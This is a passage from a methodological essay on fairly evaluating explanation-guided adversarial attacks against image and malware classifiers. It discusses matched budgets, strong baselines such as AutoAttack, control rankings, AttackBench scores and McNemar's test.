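MIG and SIM come closest to a controlled test of an explanation. MIG is MI-FGSM with integrated gradients in place of the plain gradient, and gains about 10 points. SIM averages the plain gradient over copies of the image at different brightness levels. With a black baseline, MIG and SIM do almost the same calculation, because integrated gradients multiply each pixel's value by its average gradient over darkened copies. Pixel values are never negative, so the multiplication doesn't change the sign,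 which sets the direction of the step.

MIG and SIM are within 1.2 points of each other on all 12 targets. An experimenter who compared MIG only with MI-FGSM would attribute a 10-point gain to the explanation, even though an attacker can get the same gain by averaging gradients.

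## What the cases share and how to run a fair comparison

The table covers one comparison from each group of attacks discussed so far. "Counting" shows whether the experimenters counted queries or computing time, including those used to produce the explanation.

| Case | Metric | Shared bound | Source of the explanation | Counting | Baseline | Control ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA against Carlini and Wagner | L0 | No, each attack looks for few changes | Target's weights | Time reported, not matched | Strong, but also picks pixels by gradient | None for JSMA |
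| EG-Booster | L∞ and L2 | In name | Target's weights | Time reported, not matched | Badly tuned | None |
| SHAP attack | None | Matched by eye | SHAP with full access | None | FGSM | None |
| XSub | L0 without a valid range | No | The service | "Constant", no number given | A figure from another experiment | None |
| Malware files, Rosenberg and colleagues | Features changed | No, but the same list of safe features | Substitute model | None | Random ranking | Random |
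| Word rankings, Yoo and colleagues | Words changed | Same meaning constraints | Queries to the target | All queries | Strong, including beam search | Random |
| Learned subspace, Liu and colleagues | L2 | Yes | Substitute model | Queries to the target only | HSJA without a substitute | Plain gradients |

Weak baselines and missing controls tend to occur together. EG-Booster, the SHAP attack and XSub have both, so nobody can tell how much of their reported advantage comes from the explanation.

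Unequal access is nearly as common. EG-Booster needed access to the network itself even when it was boosting a label-only attack, XSub's attacker received explanations that the baseline lacked, and Liu and colleagues' attacker had a reference model and thousands of images.

Only the word-ranking comparison has no obvious gap. It probably helped that Yoo and colleagues were benchmarking existing search methods, since researchers promoting a new attack have little reason to improve the methods they compare it with.

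### The same attacker with and without the explanation

The literature on defences already contains much of a fair protocol. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone who tests a defence to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, run the strongest attacks available, check that those attacks have converged, and publish the code, the model and every setting. They worry that people will test their own defences with weak attacks. New attacks can likewise be compared with weak baselines, so most of the advice carries over. They also call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it blindly.

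The experimenter should begin by fixing the threat model and listing everything the guided attacker has: weights, scores, explanations, a substitute, spare data. The unguided attacker should get everything on that list except the explanations. Spare data is easy to overlook. XSub's attacker, for example, has several test images of another class and copies pixels from one of them, called the golden sample. A fair unguided attacker would have those images too, and might copy randomly chosen pixels from one.

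One piece of code, separate from both attacks, should apply the same metric, bound and valid range to each. It should round each finished input to values the target would accept, measure the perturbation and record a failure if it exceeds the bound. For malware or network records, it should also check that the input is still valid. Such code would have caught XSub's out-of-range pixels and shown whether EG-Booster's L2 baselines stayed within 0.3. Both attacks should also start from the same set of inputs, all correctly classified by the model.

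For attacks with no bound, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbation instead of the success rate, because any unbounded attack should eventually succeed every time. The guided malware attack in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, for example, completely evaded four of the five CuckooTrace models, which the paper attributes to binary features that flip with a single change. When attacks succeed on every file, they can be compared only by the number of features they change.

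### Counting and tuning

An explanation can easily take more queries than the attack it guides. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, put LIME and Shapley-value methods at about 1,000 queries per input. An unguided attacker should get as many queries as the explanation and the guided attack use together, as in the earlier text example.

The experimenter also has to say what counts as a query. Wang and Jia study classifiers that take a majority vote over many partly masked copies of the input. If each vote uses 1,000 copies and an explanation needs 1,000 votes, one explanation takes 1,000 queries to the service but a million passes through the underlying model. The relevant count is the 1,000 for someone who pays per query and the million for someone who runs the model themselves. Wang and Jia's own explanation method reuses predictions the ensemble has already made, so it adds almost no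 computation.

A comparison needs to report one-off work separately from the work repeated for each photograph. Suppose XSub's attacker explains 50 images to find a golden sample. That adds 50 queries to an attack on one photograph, but only 0.05 queries per photograph to an attack on 1,000.

With white-box access, computation is naturally measured in forward and backward passes, plus running time for explanations such as TreeSHAP that don't use them. Limiting both attacks to the same number of passes shows which is more efficient. But Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker can compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so the experimenter should also run both attacks until extra steps stop helping. If the guided attack leads at 100 steps but not at 1,000, the explanation sped up the attack without improving its final result.

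Equal tuning means trying the same number of versions of each attack, on inputs that the final test doesn't use. The SHAP attack has three settings, ε, h and v, for which Mollard and colleagues give starting values. Trying five values of each gives 125 versions, while FGSM with five values of ε has five. Suppose every version of both attacks has a true evasion rate of 50%, and the experimenter measures each on 100 inputs and reports the best. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of 125 would look about 13 points better than it is, and the best of five about 6 points better. The SHAP attack would appear to win by 7 points only because more versions of it were tried. Measurement errors are similar for versions tested on the same inputs, so the real bias would be smaller, but measuring the chosen versions on fresh inputs removes it.

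Some cheap checks can catch a badly run baseline. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that

- doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate
- an iterative attack beats a single-step one
- a larger bound never lowers the success rate
- the success rate reaches 100% once the bound is large enough.

EG-Booster's baselines would have failed the second check on the ResNet, where PGD did slightly worse than FGSM under L2. They would also have failed the comparison between the L2 and L∞ results on MNIST. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing any new attack on models known to be weak. For a guided attack, a linear model is a good choice because an exact formula gives the best possible result.

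### AutoAttack as the white-box baseline

A baseline that needs no tuning avoids many of these problems. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps
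- Auto-PGD aimed at each of nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each, with a different loss
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at nine wrong classes in the same way
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Auto-PGD sets its own step size, starting at 2ε, and checks progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

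The different loss guards against the vanishing gradients that may have affected FGSM in the SHAP comparison. In its untargeted form it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the correct class's score before the softmax. For scores of 9, 5 and 1, with the correct class first, DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves it at −0.5. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, by contrast, would vanish.

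Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks whose developers had published robustness figures. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported on all but one network, and more than 10 points lower on 13. The choice of loss alone can decide a comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the targeted version with a different loss left none. A guided attack tested only against the cross-entropy version could have looked like a major improvement over unguided attacks.

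Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs the suite's four attacks at several L∞ bounds, citing Carlini and colleagues' checklist as the reason. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a "minimal test", so it is fair to expect an attack presented as strong to beat it. Their evaluation covers L∞ and L2. Under L0, σ-zero, Sparse-RS and GRS are better baselines, provided every attack uses the same definition of k.

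AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further queries per input if it runs all four attacks in full, so a guided attack that loses to it may just have done less computation. A more informative test is to add the guided attack to the ensemble as a fifth member. If it succeeds on inputs that the other four missed, it has found something new, even if its own success rate is lower. The experimenter should then give the original four the same extra computation, in case a few more restarts would have succeeded on those inputs as well.

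### What each control ranking isolates

Comparing the guided attack with a strong baseline shows whether it is effective. To test whether the explanation is responsible for its effectiveness, the experimenter changes only the ranking that the attack uses.

Replacing the explanation's ranking with a random one shows how well the rest of the attack works alone. If the attack also uses the sizes of the scores, the experimenter should shuffle the explanation's scores among the features the attacker may change, so that the control has the same mixture of large and small values. The unexplained collapse of Rosenberg and colleagues' control suggests that one shuffle isn't enough. Repeating the attack with twenty different shuffles would show how much the result depends on chance.

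A reversed ranking starts the attack with the lowest-ranked features. If it does worse than a random ranking, those features are less useful. If it does as well as the original ranking, the order hardly matters. With signed scores, the experimenter has to choose whether to reverse the ranking by value or by magnitude. Putting the most negative SHAP values first may still make a good attack, since some of those features strongly affect the model. Putting the scores closest to zero first is usually a clearer control.

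Comparing SHAP with a gradient ranking shows whether the explanation was worth computing. If the attacker has the model's weights, a SHAP ranking that only matches the gradient ranking takes more computing time without improving the attack. Without white-box access, the nearest equivalent to the gradient ranking is one built from fewer queries of the same kind, for example by removing one feature at a time.

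Another useful control is to guide the attack with the explanation of a different image from the same class. Many SHAP maps on MNIST mark roughly the middle of the image, so a map from a different 7 might work nearly as well. If it does, the attacker has learned where digits are but not much about the prediction under attack.

Suppose an experiment with equal budgets gives these invented results:

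| Version | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Best unguided attack | 54% |
| Guided attack, SHAP ranking | 62% |
| Guided attack, gradient ranking | 63% |
| Guided attack, random rankings (average) | 56% |
| Guided attack, reversed ranking | 50% |

The guided attack beats the unguided one by 8 points. It would have won by 2 points with no information about the features, so the SHAP ranking accounts for the other 6. Ranking the features by gradient would have worked as well. A paper that reported only the top two rows would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that SHAP added 8 points and that an attacker needs it.

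### Crossing curves and AttackBench's score

A single budget can give the wrong idea even when everything else is fair. Take two L0 attacks with these evasion rates:

| Features changed | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% |

At five features, guidance doubles the success rate. At 40, it lowers the rate by 10 percentage points. If both curves are straight between those points, they cross at about 28 features, where each attack succeeds 67% of the time. This pattern is plausible for an attack that picks its features only once. A good ranking quickly finds the few most useful features, but the attack later runs out of good candidates. A slower search keeps revising its choices.

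Someone could publish either row alone and report a clear win. The experimenter should therefore plot the whole curve and choose the budget that matters before seeing the results. The first row is relevant to a malware author who can safely alter five features, and the second to an engineer testing the model's worst case at 40 features.

Averaging across budgets doesn't solve the problem. Between 5 and 40 features, the guided attack averages 60% and the unguided one 55%, so a summary score would favour guidance and hide the fact that it does worse at larger budgets.

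Summary scores are still useful for ranking many attacks at once. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It wraps the target model to count every forward and backward pass, stops each attack after 2,000 passes per input, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found by then. For attacks with a fixed bound, it searches for the smallest bound at which they succeed, so that they can be compared with minimum-norm attacks.

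For each input, the benchmark also records the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. These records together form an imaginary "best attack". The score of a real attack on one model, its local optimality, is

ξ = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy before any attack, and ε₀ is the smallest bound at which the best attack fools the model on every input. A is the area under the curve of the model's accuracy against the perturbation bound, from 0 to ε₀, for the attack being tested, and A* is the same area for the best attack. A score ξ of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every input, and 0 means it never succeeded within ε₀. The average of ξ over several models is the global optimality, which determines the ranking.

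If the model starts with every input right, the area is just the average perturbation needed, counting anything above ε₀ as ε₀. Suppose two attacks need these perturbations:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Unguided | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.300 |
| Best of both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.267 |

With ρ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.5, the guided attack scores (0.5 − 0.333)/(0.5 − 0.267) = 0.71 and the unguided attack scores 0.86. Yet at a bound of 0.1, only the guided attack succeeds on any input, so these curves cross as well.

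On CIFAR-10 under L∞, global optimality was 97.6% for targeted Auto-PGD, 94.6% for repeated FGSM steps, and 62.9% for single-step FGSM. Single-step FGSM used only about 60 of its 2,000 allowed passes, including those spent searching for a bound, so a new attack may beat it only because it uses more passes.

Cinà and colleagues also found that the same attack can perform very differently in different software libraries. Auto-PGD under L1 scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in another library, which by default made five random starts instead of one. The extra starts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller bounds. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored 36.2%, while a version with a different default loss scored 95.9%. Anyone who takes a baseline from a library should first check that it reproduces a published result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and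 colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice and describes an online leaderboard that can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones.

A guided attack could enter AttackBench if it computed its explanations through the wrapped model, where the software would count the passes. But the benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks on images, and it mostly uses default settings, so it doesn't meet the equal-tuning requirement. The scores also depend on the hardest input. If the example above had a fourth input for which both attacks needed a perturbation of 5, ε₀ would rise to 5 and both would score 0.99. Two attacks can therefore have similar scores even when they differ greatly on the other inputs.

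### Testing both attacks on the same inputs

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks example by example. This also makes a statistical test much more sensitive. Suppose both attacks run on the same 1,000 inputs, and the guided attack fools the model on 660 and the unguided one on 630:

| | Unguided succeeds | Unguided fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guided succeeds | 600 | 60 |
| Guided fails | 30 | 310 |

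A test that treats these as two separate samples of 1,000 gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap of this size would often occur by chance between equally good attacks. But the two attacks had the same result on 910 inputs, which say nothing about which one is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 90. If the attacks were equally good, each would be expected to win about 45 of them. The test statistic is

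(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. The lead is still only 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5 points, but it is unlikely to be luck.

This test requires each attack's result on each input, so the totals of 660 and 630 aren't enough. If the unguided attack alone had succeeded on 5 inputs and the guided attack alone on 35, the totals would be the same, but the statistic would be 22.5. Papers should therefore include a file that lists these results.

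The test can't show why one attack did better, and it is easy to misuse on an attack like EG-Booster, which keeps all of its baseline's successes, so the baseline can never succeed on an input where EG-Booster fails. Ten extra successes among 10,000 images would give a statistic of (10 − 0)²/10 = 10, the same as above, even if they came from random retries. For such an attack, the useful comparison is between the explanation's ranking and a control ranking inside the same procedure. With 20 random rankings, the experimenter can average each input's 20 results and run a paired test of the explanation's results against these averages.

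### The cost of the protocol, and when less is enough

One SHAP version, one gradient version, one reversed version, 20 random versions and one unguided attack make 24 runs. EG-Booster took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so 24 runs on 1,000 images would take 180 hours on the same graphics card. Current hardware is faster, and the random versions don't need SHAP. Measuring an evasion curve can multiply the running time. An attack that adds features in order gives the whole L0 curve in one run, because the experimenter only has to record how many features it had changed when it first succeeded. A fixed-bound attack under L2 or L∞ has to run again for each bound tested. With ten bounds, a binary search for the smallest successful one takes at most four runs of each attack per input, or up to about 720 hours in total.

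A pilot with 200 inputs and five random rankings takes nine runs and about 14 hours at one bound. It won't detect a lead of 3 points, but it can detect a large one. For example, if the SHAP version alone succeeds on 30 inputs and a random version alone succeeds on 10, the lead is 10 points and McNemar's statistic is again 10. If the pilot shows no sign of a lead, someone looking for a large effect can stop there.

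Some claims need a much simpler comparison. To show that an explanation holds enough information to fool a model, an experimenter needs a stated budget and a random control, but not the strongest unguided attacks. To show that a guided attack finds weaknesses that other attacks miss, an experimenter only needs to add it to AutoAttack with matched computation, without the ranking controls. An engineer who only wants to know how robust a model is can run the strongest attacks available for the chosen metric, whether or not explanations guide them.

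The full protocol is necessary when someone claims that the explanation itself makes an attack stronger. To save time, the experimenter can start with the gradient ranking if the attacker has the model's weights, or the random ranking if not. Each takes one extra run on the pilot inputs, and if either works as well as the explanation on those inputs, the claim is already doubtful.
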